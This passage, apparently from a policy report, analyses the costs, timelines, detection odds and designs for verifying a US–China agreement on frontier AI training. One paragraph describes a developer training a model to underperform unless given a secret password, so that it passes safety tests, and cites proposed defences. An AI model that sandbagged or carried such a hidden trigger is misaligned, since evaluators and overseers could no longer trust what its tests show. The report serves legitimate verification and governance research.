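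The INF arrangement has an advantage for two states that distrust each other, because a state that stopped paying its own inspectors would mainly hurt itself. If the two states instead split the cost of a single inspectorate equally, either could halve the inspectorate's budget by refusing to pay. The trusted cluster would still need joint funding, because neither side would trust a cluster that the other had bought alone.

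Multilateral inspectorates rely mostly on assessed contributions, which each member pays according to an agreed scale. States also reimburse the OPCW for verifying their declared chemical weapons and former production sites. In 2026 the OPCW expects only about €248,000 from these reimbursements, compared with €80 million in assessed contributions.

An AI agreement could charge a fee for every declared chip. In the estimate above, the fee would be about $190 a year per chip in the low case and $1,040 in the high case. Unlike assessed contributions, this income would rise automatically as a state added chips. However, the fee would give owners another reason not to declare chips.

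Companies would bear some of the cost in any case, because they own many of the chips. Before the chemical weapons treaty took effect, congressional analysts thought an inspection might cost a chemical company $10,000 to $500,000, depending partly on how much it disrupted production. Krass mentions an insurance fund to protect small firms. The Congressional Budget Office expected the government to compensate private factories for output lost under the arms treaties. A data center owner who stopped work for an inspection could reasonably ask for similar compensation.

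### A small share of a very large sum

One state's million chips and the data centers that house them would cost $40 billion to $80 billion at the chip prices used in the estimate. Verification over five years would add about 2 percent to that cost in the low case and 6.5 percent in the high case. These percentages would be smaller if the base cost also included the electricity and staff needed to run the data centers.

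The largest American technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and other capital projects. If we assume that about $400 billion a year goes to AI data centers, checking both states would cost between 0.1 and 0.5 percent of that amount, a minor expense for the companies.

No existing inspectorate has a budget on that scale. The low case for one state comes to $187 million a year, almost as much as the IAEA has for nuclear verification worldwide. The high case for both states is about $2.1 billion a year, roughly ten times the IAEA's amount. Companies spend on data centers because they expect to earn the money back, whereas an inspectorate has to ask governments for money every year or two, and the best result it can report is that no one broke the agreement.

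Governments have lately been reluctant to increase such budgets. The nuclear, test-ban and chemical organisations all have budgets with zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, so inflation reduces what they can buy. Members also don't always pay their agreed contributions. The EU expressed strong concern that €124.2 million, nearly a third of the regular contributions due to the IAEA for 2025, was still unpaid. In November 2025, 32 OPCW members were behind on their payments.

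According to Krass, the IAEA's safeguards budget stayed at about $70 million a year, adjusted for inflation, from 1984 to the mid-1990s, while the amount of nuclear material under its safeguards kept growing. Between 1990 and 1994, inspection work fell from 11,000 person-days a year to about 9,500. The share of facilities where the agency fully met its own goals fell from 83 percent to 68 percent. The EU now says that safeguards will probably need more money again, for much the same reason.

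An AI inspectorate with a fixed budget would probably fall behind sooner than a nuclear one, because companies can add chips much faster than countries build reactors. If the declared total grew tenfold to ten million chips while the size of violation that matters stayed at 20,000 chips, the verifier would need about ten times as many random checks to have the same chance of finding a violation.

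## What does delay cost?

An inspectorate with a fixed budget falls behind as the number of chips grows, and one that opens late is behind from the start. Engineers need years to build the stronger checks. Developers may have to wait for clearance before they train or release a model, and a violation can continue for weeks before the verifier notices it. Shortening one of these delays often lengthens another, because an agreement that starts soon has to rely on weaker checks, which take longer to detect a violation.

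### When could checking start?

In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computation, but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would produce monitoring hardware for data centers and a neutral data center that both sides trust. Elsewhere they write "a few years", so five is a rough guess. States could already verify some agreements, such as a project in which they pool chips or money for a shared goal. For detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons, five years of work would improve verifiability only from "very limited" to "limited".

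The five years start when serious work begins. Baker and colleagues found that most of the research problems they listed had received little or no work by early 2025. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices and announced another $2 million to $10 million for 2025, compared with $50 million a year in the previous section's low case. If serious work began in January 2027, the full system would be ready around the start of 2032.

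Baker and colleagues give no dates, but they say whistleblower programs are ready to implement. In March 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a *Summary* of its researchers' longer paper on verification. The *Summary* describes in-person inspections as almost ready to use, since inspectors can count chips and install cameras with current technology. Chips that report their own location need better tamper-proofing first, because a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and fake the report.

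Koopmanschap and Barten sound more optimistic, but they count shutting chips down as a fallback. They consider today's methods technically sufficient for known facilities because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building if doubts remain. For new chips, the last resort is to halt production, which is feasible because one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and three make the fast memory. On this view, states could start now if they were willing to switch off whatever they couldn't check. The five years are for developing a way to check chips while they keep working.

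| Method | Earliest use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs, interviews | Now | Unknown effect against a determined state |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Almost immediately | The host must let them in |
| Tracking of newly made chips | Now, with manufacturers' cooperation | Does not cover chips already sold |
| Satellite search | Under a year | Small or disguised sites |
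| Power sensors and network taps | No date; needs research, testing and manufacture | A prover could fool them |
| Chips that report their location or work | No date; needs better tamper-proofing | Old chips may need replacing |
| All rules on data center computation | Five years of serious effort | Needs new hardware and a neutral data center |

Cryptographic proofs have no expected date for practical use either. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven open problems that must be solved first, including finding number formats that suit proofs and a way to commit to data as it crosses the network.

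### What takes the time

Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting a device, then having the best available attackers try to break it, and only then manufacturing it in bulk. The order matters because engineers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If the parties to a treaty skipped the attack testing, they could install a million devices before discovering that all of them had the same flaw.

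Some tests take a long time because they check whether something stays stable. A verifier who recognises work by its pattern of electric current needs to know whether the pattern will be the same next year. Kimpson recorded a chip over five days and found that the pattern for generating text stayed stable, with a false alarm rate of 0.6 percent on the test days, but the pattern for an idle chip was less stable. A treaty would require the pattern to stay stable for much longer, through years of software updates.

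Installation time depends on how many devices the verifier wants. If a technician can fit 20 sensors a day (an invented rate), 200 technicians would take a week to put one on each of a state's 20,000 racks and a year to put one on each of its million chips. Replacing the chips would take longer. If owners replace a fifth of their chips each year, 400,000 old ones will still be running three years after secure models go on sale, 20 times as many as the secret run requires. This is a good argument for devices that fit onto existing chips.

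AI could shorten part of the delay. Baker and colleagues expect it to reduce the cost of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers intended. Searching for flaws should also get faster. Factories, technicians and inspectors will speed up less, as will two governments that have to agree on every component.

### Waiting for clearance

The agreement in the running example requires notice and monitoring but not permission, so a developer waits only until the monitors are in place. But four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would make developers get an authority's approval before training.

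A hold usually costs a developer more in lost lead over competitors than in idle hardware. At the previous section's prices, and with a five-year life, 20,000 chips lose $13 million to $27 million of their value each month, and the developer can usually give them other work during the hold. Suppose a new model would earn $200 million a month more than the old one until a competitor matches it six months later. If only this developer has to wait a month, it loses $200 million, a sixth of the extra revenue. If the competitor also has to wait a month, the six months start later and the loss is small. Equal holds are therefore much easier to accept than unequal ones, though developers in countries outside the agreement would gain ground under either.

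Much of the checking can happen before training ends. The search for hidden data centers doesn't depend on any particular model, so no release needs to wait for it. The verifier can re-run segments of the training while the rest continues, and Baker and colleagues suggest repeating safety tests at regular intervals of training computation. Only the tests of the finished model have to wait until training ends. If checking the records takes six weeks and testing the finished model takes two, doing both after training delays the release by eight weeks. Checking the records during training cuts the delay to about two weeks. In exchange, the developer risks failing a check after it has spent most of the money.

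A hold is easiest to justify before a step that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, after which anyone can keep a copy. By contrast, a government can stop a training run in its second week, and a company can withdraw a model from its own servers.

### Finding the run before it ends

To stop the secret run within its three months, the verifier needs

detection time + response time < time the prover needs

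Responding to a suspected violation can take longer than detecting it. Baker and colleagues describe escalating steps for ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to more intrusive access. If the 149 random checks from the earlier example are spread evenly over 90 days, the verifier finds the run after about 30 days on average. The table shows how a slow response uses up the remaining time.

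| Days needed to respond | Days left to detect | Chance of detecting in time with 149 checks over 90 days | Increase in checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 95% | None |
| 30 | 60 | 87% | 1.5 times |
| 60 | 30 | 63% | 3 times |
| 80 | 10 | 28% | 9 times |

The last column uses Baker and colleagues' rule of thumb that making most checks X times faster costs about X times as much. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. To catch a run before it finishes, the verifier sets its target at a fraction of the run and samples chips on a rolling basis. A prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because the verifier then samples each chip more often. According to Shavit, this tactic improves the prover's odds of escaping by under 5 percent.

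The trusted cluster of 230 chips that re-runs 149 segments in three months costs about $9 million. Doing the same work every week would take about 3,000 chips and $120 million, and doing it every day would take about 21,000 chips and $830 million. Recurring costs rise roughly in proportion to how often the work is done, but one-off costs such as research do not. More frequent checks also don't help when the method can't detect the violation at all, since photographing a disguised building twice as often won't reveal what is inside. Baker and colleagues point out that saving a few hours is worth little if governments then spend days deliberating.

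A temporary shutdown can be a cheaper way to gain time. If an alarm goes off at a building with 10,000 chips, switching it off for a day wastes $220,000 to $440,000 of hardware value and stops any secret run while inspectors ask questions. Switching off all million chips for a week would waste $150 million to $310 million. Neither figure includes the cost to customers who lose service, and Baker and colleagues warn that the economic cost of such pauses could be high.

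Gan applies the same inequality to a pause in frontier AI, where the relevant time is how long a secret programme needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. (The IAEA reasons the same way when it sets how often to inspect nuclear material.) In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because it had been learning from the leader's progress and has less left to learn as it gets closer. After a year of the pause it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because computing power keeps growing while both sides are paused. If the follower starts cheating after a year and the verifier detects it ten months later, the follower is already ahead even though the verifier has met a standard of "detection within a year".

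A slow response does as much harm here as slow detection. If the leader needs a month to restart its own programme, the last date at which the pause can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and needing two months moves it to month 10.9. The leader has even less time against a follower with equal computing power, which would need only 4.4 months to close the same six-month gap.

Gan's example also shows that monitoring can deter cheating without being likely to detect it in time. At the start, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret advance within the 12 months, and takes 31 months on average. With Gan's assumed payoffs, even this risk of being caught makes cheating unattractive. A 95 percent chance of timely detection would cost about 4.5 times what either country gains from the agreement. All of this assumes that being overtaken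 for a while is decisive. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced level of AI first.

### A threshold that catches less each year

An agreement needs a threshold for which runs count. In the running example, it could be 60,000 chip-months, the size of the secret run. Suppose that every year better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability. After one year, a state could train an equally capable model with 30,000 chip-months without declaring the run or breaking any rule. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary projects cross the threshold and take up the inspectors' time.

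The two states could lower the line each year to keep covering the same capability, but then they would be looking for something smaller. The next table assumes that each state's computing power, measured in today's chips, also doubles every year. Both rates are invented, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

| Years from now | Chips needed for the three-month run | Share of the state's computing power | Chance that 149 checks find it | Checks needed for 95% |
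|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.125% | 17% | 2,396 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 0.03% | 5% | 9,585 |

For declared chips, this is a manageable problem. By then, re-running 9,585 segments of the same size would still take only about 0.2 percent of the state's computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten also think monitoring of known facilities can continue as the threshold falls, though at a rising cost.

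The main problem with delay is hidden sites, which become harder to find as the secret run needs fewer chips. A site with 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips needs large water-cooled chillers or cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that looked for data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At the rate in the table, the secret run shrinks to 10,000 chips in one year and to 1,000 in a little over four, both within the five years of preparation. A state that actively hides its site can hide a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips even now.

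Waiting also leaves more chips to trace. Epoch AI's public catalogue, which covers only large sites, has located 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. If the stock doubles while they negotiate, that search will have to cover another 20 million chips.

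Four proposals ban training above a set number of operations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the loosest. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, that thousandfold gap is about ten years of progress. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. States could extend that time by limiting chip production or large research experiments, which Baker and colleagues call costly.

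### Start with weak checks or wait for strong ones?

The methods that are ready now become less useful over time. Whistleblower programs and interviews work best while AI projects still employ hundreds of people, and satellites work best while a dangerous run still requires a large building. If a state waits until 2032 for better devices, these simple methods may no longer help.

Starting early can also improve later checks, because records can become more useful over time. Baker and colleagues suggest storing training programs securely and re-examining them once the tests improve, so a state that cheats today would also risk being caught by later methods.

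However, weak checks may never be replaced by strong ones. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, and the organisation responsible for a complete ban is still preparing for it to take effect. Nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities until discoveries in the early 1990s forced a change. Each upgrade needs the other side's consent, and a state has less leverage to get it after signing, because its rival already has the agreement it wanted.

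A rough calculation shows how large this risk has to be before waiting is better. Let v be the yearly value of an agreement with weak checks, as a share of its value with strong ones. Let z be the chance that starting weak prevents the upgrade, and Y the number of years for which strong checks would stay useful. If the strong checks take five years to build, starting early is better when

z × Y × (1 − v) < 5 × v

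If weak checks give 30 percent of the value of strong ones, and strong ones would stay useful for ten years, starting early with weak checks is better than waiting as long as the chance of getting stuck with them is below 21 percent. If falling thresholds cut those ten years to five, the limit rises to 43 percent. It rises further if the research might fail, because a state that waited would then have gained nothing.

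The answer depends on v, which can be negative for a freeze, since a state that complies may fall behind one that cheats. The agreement in the running example requires only notice and monitoring, so even poor checks should be worth something. Starting it early therefore makes sense, provided that neither government treats the absence of alarms as proof that the other is complying.

An expiry date would make it harder for weak checks to become permanent, because the parties would have to defend them again. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START as perhaps the closest precedent. That treaty ran for 15 years and could be extended five years at a time, and a party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Fifteen years is far too long for an AI threshold, because if the computation needed halved every year, it would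 fall more than 30,000-fold in that time, and the 20,000-chip run would fit on a single chip.

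## How does the required certainty change the design of an agreement?

How much certainty a state needs depends partly on what the agreement asks of it. Rearranged, the earlier comparison between an agreement and an open race gives the detection probability a state needs before an agreement makes it less likely to fall permanently behind:

P > 1 − r / (q × c)

As before, q is the chance that the rival tries a secret run, c is the chance that an unnoticed run gives the rival a lasting lead, and r is the chance that the rival would win an open race. If q stays at one half under every agreement, c might be 0.1 when the agreement requires only warning, 0.2 when large runs must also pass safety tests that slow honest developers, and 1 under a halt.

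A leading state that thinks its rival has a 5 percent chance of winning an open race needs a detection probability above 90 percent for the halt, as before, but only 50 percent for the monitored agreement and close to zero for the warning agreement. A state that gives its rival a 30 percent chance needs a minimum detection probability only for the halt. These inputs are invented, but c depends on the agreement's terms, which negotiators can change.

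### Notification and warning

In the lightest design, each state announces its large training runs and reports dangerous AI incidents. Each then checks the other's declarations with its own intelligence and with interviews.

The planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents goes less far than this. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the proposal was for notice of incidents that threaten national security. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the planned dialogue and incident channel have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI work. She would therefore judge them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary and non-binding, and aim to make rivals more transparent to each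 other so that an accident is less likely to escalate. Lonergan sees some common ground because both governments worry about AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons, although both want its military advantages.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also warns against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. It says even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is too much to hope for in the next phase. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' military maritime consultations. They think such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides.

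A hotline can be worth having even if the other state keeps many secrets, because one honest call might prevent a crisis. But a state that wants to know about every large training run can't rely only on what its rival reports. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight. Self-reporting by states is no more reliable. Harack and colleagues point out that governments have failed to report consistently during major health emergencies, despite the World Health Organization's rules.

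Under this design, the prover's easiest option is to run the secret training inside a data center it has already declared. Satellite images would show only the activity expected there, and nobody would be metering the chips. The earlier example gave a 26 percent chance of a report if 30 people knew. Intelligence gathering could raise that figure and careful vetting of staff could lower it, so 10 to 40 percent seems a fair estimate.

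Some treaty terms could raise certainty without adding much burden. START required both sides to broadcast flight data from missile tests without encryption, and the Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed reconnaissance flights. Harack and colleagues recommend looking for similar terms in AI agreements. They also favor detailed declarations, because the verifier then needs to find only one discrepancy instead of reconstructing everything the prover did. The agreement could limit the number and complexity of declarations so that a state can't overwhelm the verifier with paperwork.

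### A monitored training threshold

The next design keeps the duty to declare and adds sensors on the racks, inspections, and a trusted cluster that re-runs random segments of declared work. If every re-run worked as a check, 149 of them would have a 95 percent chance of finding the 20,000-chip run on declared chips. The run could be disguised or the records faulty, so 80 to 90 percent is a more cautious estimate.

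The prover would then do better with a hidden data center, where the invented chance of discovery was 30 percent. The whole regime therefore still provides only about 30 percent certainty, and the leading state needs 50 percent. Adding a second search method as good as the first would be enough if it were independent of the first, because the two together would find the site 51 percent of the time.

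Despite all its equipment, this design may be barely more likely to detect cheating than the warning agreement, but it makes cheating much more expensive. Instead of using chips it already had, a prover would have to secretly obtain and house 20,000 more, which would cost $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion at the earlier prices. That cost would deter some states, though probably not one that expected a lasting lead.

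A threshold also measures the size of a training run, which is only a rough guide to its danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The paper uses training computation as a stand-in because AI safety is not yet understood well enough for such a rule.

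### A halt or a strict deployment rule

Scher and colleagues would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research while leaving current, safe AI applications available. A state that stops on these terms needs to know about nearly every chip its rival has. If the rival has a million chips, accounting for 98 percent of them leaves 20,000, exactly enough for the secret run. To keep the unaccounted chips to half that number as a safety margin, the verifier has to account for 99 percent. If the computation needed for the run halved every year, as in the earlier invented example, the run would need 2,500 chips after three years, and the verifier would have to account for more than 99.75 percent even without a safety margin.

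Hidden chips are the weakest point of a halt, while a rule that allows only approved models to run may be weakest at the approval itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes network taps that would record enough to link every pass through a model to a particular chip and time. Analysts in a facility with no outside connections would check random samples of these records for unapproved models.

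But a developer could train a model to perform poorly unless a query contains a secret password. The model would pass its safety tests, and the taps would correctly show that an approved model was running. Harack and colleagues suggest several defences, including small training experiments to estimate how capable a model trained with the same algorithm should be. The experiments would require access to the algorithm, which may be the most sensitive thing the developer has.

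The table compares the designs for one state with a million chips. The likely certainty and degree of exposure for each design are judgements, and the money and computing figures are based on earlier estimates and assumptions.

| | Warning | Monitored threshold | Halt or strict deployment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation it can catch | A large site built carelessly, or a run that someone reports | A 20,000-chip run on declared chips | A much smaller run, or use of an unapproved model |
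| Weakest subgoal | No undeclared work by known chips | No hidden data centers | No hidden data centers; for deployment, declared work obeys the rules |
| Certainty the leading state needs | Almost none | Over 50% | Over 90% |
| Likely certainty for the 20,000-chip run | 10–40% | About 30%; 80–90% on declared chips | About 30% at first; perhaps 60–80% once states have traced nearly all chips |
| Money over five years | Under $100 million, plus intelligence | $0.5–5 billion | $5 billion, or $35 billion if all chips need replacing |
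| Exposure of secrets | Low to moderate: site lists and what staff know | Moderate: training records enter a trusted cluster | High: access to nearly all chips, perhaps including military ones |
| Delay | Almost none | About five years for the full system | Five years or more, unless states switch off what they can't check |
| Slower computation | None | About 10,000 chips, if repeatable results cost 1% | 1–3% of permitted inference; large training runs stop |

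On these figures, the leading state should accept the warning agreement and refuse the other two. It might reconsider the halt if it thought racing was more dangerous. If it raised its estimate of the chance of losing everything in an open race from 5 percent to 20, the certainty it needs would fall from 90 percent to 60, which a mature system might provide.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

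Shih and colleagues ask how a broad governance goal can become a concrete, checkable claim. They then distinguish three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. A natural way to sort the familiar methods is to put inspectors, interviews and regulators under oversight, re-execution and cryptographic proofs under proof, and taps, chip features and neutral data centers under infrastructure.

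On that reading, oversight is the quickest to start but the easiest to deceive, and proofs cover only declared work. Only infrastructure could account for nearly all the work of a million chips, but it takes the longest to build and both states have to trust the equipment. A warning agreement needs mainly oversight, while a monitored threshold needs all three methods. States still need satellites and spies to look for hidden data centers, because none of the three methods would reliably find one.

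Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by what the inspected state must allow. National technical means need little or no access, a second group needs the state's approval, and the rest need rules about hardware. This order helps in judging how an agreement might fail. If the inspected state stops cooperating, a warning agreement keeps much of its evidence, while an agreement based on a monitored threshold immediately loses most of it.

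The more immediate problem for builders of verification equipment is that nobody has decided what to verify. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* explains that some tools can support several rules, while others suit only one claim, such as that the model on a set of chips has passed certain tests. It asks companies and governments which claims matter most.

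### Narrower rules and higher thresholds

Negotiators can reduce the work of verification by agreeing to narrower rules. Baker and colleagues show that some rules can be verified without meeting all four subgoals. If an agreement only caps how many chips a state may own, the verifier doesn't need to know what the chips do and only has to look for undeclared ones. If a rule only requires a company to run the model it says it is running, the verifier needs to confirm that the company described its work accurately. The cap removes three of the four subgoals, but it saves less work than that suggests because the verifier must still search for hidden data centers.

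A rule that covers only training is easier to verify, because the verifier doesn't need to know exactly what chips are doing if they can't train a large model. Suppose the state locks half its million chips into groups too small to be practical for training. A secret run on 20,000 of the remaining chips would use 4 percent of them, rather than 2 percent of the full million, so 74 random checks would give the certainty that previously took 149. The verifier would still have to make sure that the locks held.

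States could also decide to tolerate larger violations. If the smallest run that mattered used 100,000 chips, the verifier could keep the same margin of one half and look for 50,000, which would take only 59 checks for 95 percent certainty. At the earlier rate of about a kilowatt per chip, a hidden site for 50,000 chips would draw 50 megawatts and be harder to disguise. This makes sense only if a run on 40,000 chips is harmless.

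Agreements also have a practical lower limit on how much computing power they can control. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have about the computing power of 33 AI chips of the same generation. An agreement that tried to control clusters of a few dozen AI chips would therefore have to track consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues limit their own proposals to thousands of AI chips used for several months.

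### Chip features or external devices

Security features inside an AI chip are as close as possible to the computation, and Baker and colleagues expect that they could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They would also be hard for poorly equipped attackers to alter. But firms such as NVIDIA or Huawei might have to help create a new feature, and it would take years to reach enough chips. Each state would also have to trust a design that the other may have influenced.

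External devices are a better starting point for two rivals because both can examine the simpler chips inside them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy some of these devices in as little as several months of focused work, although the full system would take about five years.

A halt might justify chips that can prevent a violation as well as reveal one. Such a chip would run at full capability only with a current licence. If the lock worked, there would be no violation to detect, so detection time would not matter. Deciding who issues the licences is difficult. If the prover issued them under the verifier's observation, it could leave the agreement with all its hardware working. If the verifier issued them, the prover would lose full use of its chips by leaving, but a rival would also be able to switch them off. The two states could divide the authority among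 several key holders. If there were five holders and all had to approve, each would have a veto, and destroying one site could block every future licence. Requiring approval from any three of the five would avoid both problems.

### Who checks, and where

Two rivals can inspect each other directly, as the Americans and Soviets did, or have a third country do the inspections. An international body could also check whether each state had put the agreed rules into its own law, much as such bodies do in civil aviation, and leave the detailed checks to national regulators. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether direct or indirect checks are better, but they expect verifiers to prefer direct ones, which give more reliable information, and provers to prefer indirect ones, which protect more secrets.

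Direct checks look necessary for the 20,000-chip run because a national regulator could be helping to hide it. A third party is more useful for settling disputes, since it has less reason to invent a violation and other governments may believe its findings. But it would struggle to use the best evidence about hidden sites, because intelligence agencies rarely let outsiders examine their sources. The joint secretariat in Daley's reference case falls between these options. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

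An agreement would be easier to verify if the chips were in fewer, larger data centers. If the million chips were in 20 buildings instead of 100, the secret run would fit in one building, and inspectors would need to visit 19 buildings rather than 78 for 95 percent certainty. At the earlier rate, permanent monitoring posts would cost about $660 million a year for 20 buildings, compared with $3.3 billion for 100.

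Harack and colleagues suggest that states might move some ordinary AI work into neutral data centers. Records could then stay in the building where the verifier tests them. States would also have a reason to comply, because they might lose the chips they kept there if they broke the agreement.

Concentrating chips makes them easier to attack, so armed forces would object. A possible compromise would require all large training runs to take place in big, known data centers but let states run finished models in sealed containers at secret locations. A state that left the agreement would put its training centers at risk, but a rival could not count on destroying that state's military AI in a first strike. Harack and colleagues describe the containers as highly speculative.

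### Layers that fail in different ways

One trick can defeat several layers of verification, so negotiators should pair methods that fail in different ways. Confidential computing, for example, is vulnerable to someone who tampers with the chip. Tracking chips from the factory until installation would make such tampering harder.

Devices and staff reports also complement each other. To defeat chip features or taps at the hardware level, a prover would probably need specialists in hardware security. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200, including graduate students. A verifier might be able to identify most of the leading ones and offer them a private way to report a violation. It would be less likely to know about specialists trained inside an intelligence agency, where a determined state would look first.

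Every additional layer also exposes something, so a state that needs only warning has little reason to accept all six.

### When a finding is ambiguous

Many findings will prove neither compliance nor cheating. An interview may produce an odd answer, or a meter may record a pattern that has an innocent cause. Baker and colleagues list responses that become steadily more severe:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation. They cite Krass's advice to give this job to a standing commission of experts, who can deal promptly with misunderstandings and technical breaches.
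2. It investigates the suspicious site, company or group of employees more intensively, for instance by sampling more chips there. Nuclear inspectors sometimes have a facility's whole inventory established again, which is slow and costly.
3. It gets more intrusive access, with the prover's cooperation. A test that normally returns only "yes" or "no" could release more detail, though even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm. More people could also read the prover's records, starting with its own employees and ending, if necessary, with the verifier's staff reading the code.
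4. It demands a temporary shutdown of some or all of the prover's computing clusters during the investigation. This would stop a violation on declared chips but not one at a hidden site.
5. The enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability.

Partial penalties make it less useful to cheat through several small gaps. A prover might leave four separate gaps of 5,000 chips in its records, each too small and uncertain to justify ending the agreement, but together enough for the secret run. The prover would gain much less from these gaps if the agreement required it to switch off one chip for every chip it couldn't account for.

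Agreed steps for resolving alarms also reduce the cost of false ones. The building meters in the earlier example produced about nine false alarms in three months. Suppose an explanation costs $10,000 and settles 80 percent of alarms. An investigation costs $1 million and settles 90 percent of the rest, and intrusive access, used for any that remain, costs $10 million. The nine alarms would then cost about $3.7 million on average. If each one instead caused a diplomatic crisis costing $100 million, the total would be $900 million.

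When false alarms do less harm, a verifier can set its instruments to react to weaker signs. For example, if a measurement of total chip time has a typical error of 1 percent, a verifier that accepts a 1 percent false alarm rate will detect a 2 percent shortfall only 37 percent of the time. Accepting a 10 percent false alarm rate raises that to 76 percent without any new equipment. The higher rate is sensible only if an alarm leads to a question rather than straight to sanctions.

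The steps need deadlines, because a cheat benefits from every week of discussion. If explanations may take 14 days and investigations 30, the verifier has to notice a 90-day run within its first 46 days to finish investigating before the run ends. The 149 checks, spread evenly, would detect it that early in about 78 percent of cases. A prover that refuses to cooperate also has to face consequences. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a separate violation and presuming that it indicates a more serious one. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors shows that this presumption can be wrong, but without it a guilty state could hide its violation by refusing to cooperate.

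The more severe steps need safeguards too. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that nobody can abuse the power to shut down a rival's computers. In an agreement between two states, however, this could give the accused a veto. A neutral third member of the commission would help, even if the two rivals did all the inspecting.

### Adding access in stages

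Neither state has to accept full access on the first day. Harack and colleagues expect states to fear sudden shifts in power, and they describe several ways to move gradually.

Cryptographic escrow is the most useful option for the running example. Each state lists the location and equipment of its 100 data centers, but at first gives the other state only a hash of each entry. It then reveals randomly chosen entries, perhaps five a month, and inspectors visit those sites. If two entries were false, the chance of revealing at least one would be 28 percent within three months and 84 percent within a year. The states could speed up the schedule as they became more comfortable. However, the slow start gives a state that lied more time before it is likely to be caught, and a hash can't show that a site is missing from the list.

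An agreement could also begin with exemptions for sensitive work, but they would have to be small. If each state could exempt 5 percent of its chips for military use, it would have 50,000 unchecked chips, more than twice what the secret run requires. An exemption of 1 percent would stay within the safety margin. Even so, each state would learn something about how much computing its rival's armed forces use from the size of the rival's requests.

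A third party could carry out the first inspections, with the rival's own inspectors taking over later. An escrow could delay the release of the inspectors' reports, by less time each year. States might also begin with the newest AI chips and add older ones later, or move computing into neutral data centers in equal steps.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker (2023) concludes from the history of nuclear arms control that states should start with an incomplete verification system that has the authorities and precedents to close its gaps quickly once there is political will. A warning agreement could prepare for this by including a few short-notice inspections a year. These would add little certainty at first, but when states wanted to close the gaps, each would already have rules for escorting inspectors and officials who had practised them.

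The rules will need revision in any case, because companies adapt to them. After the United States restricted which chips NVIDIA could sell to China, NVIDIA designed several new ones for the Chinese market. An agreement that defined an AI chip only once would encourage companies to do the same. The two states could let their expert commission update the definition on a fixed schedule, so that it could cover new chips without renegotiating the treaty.
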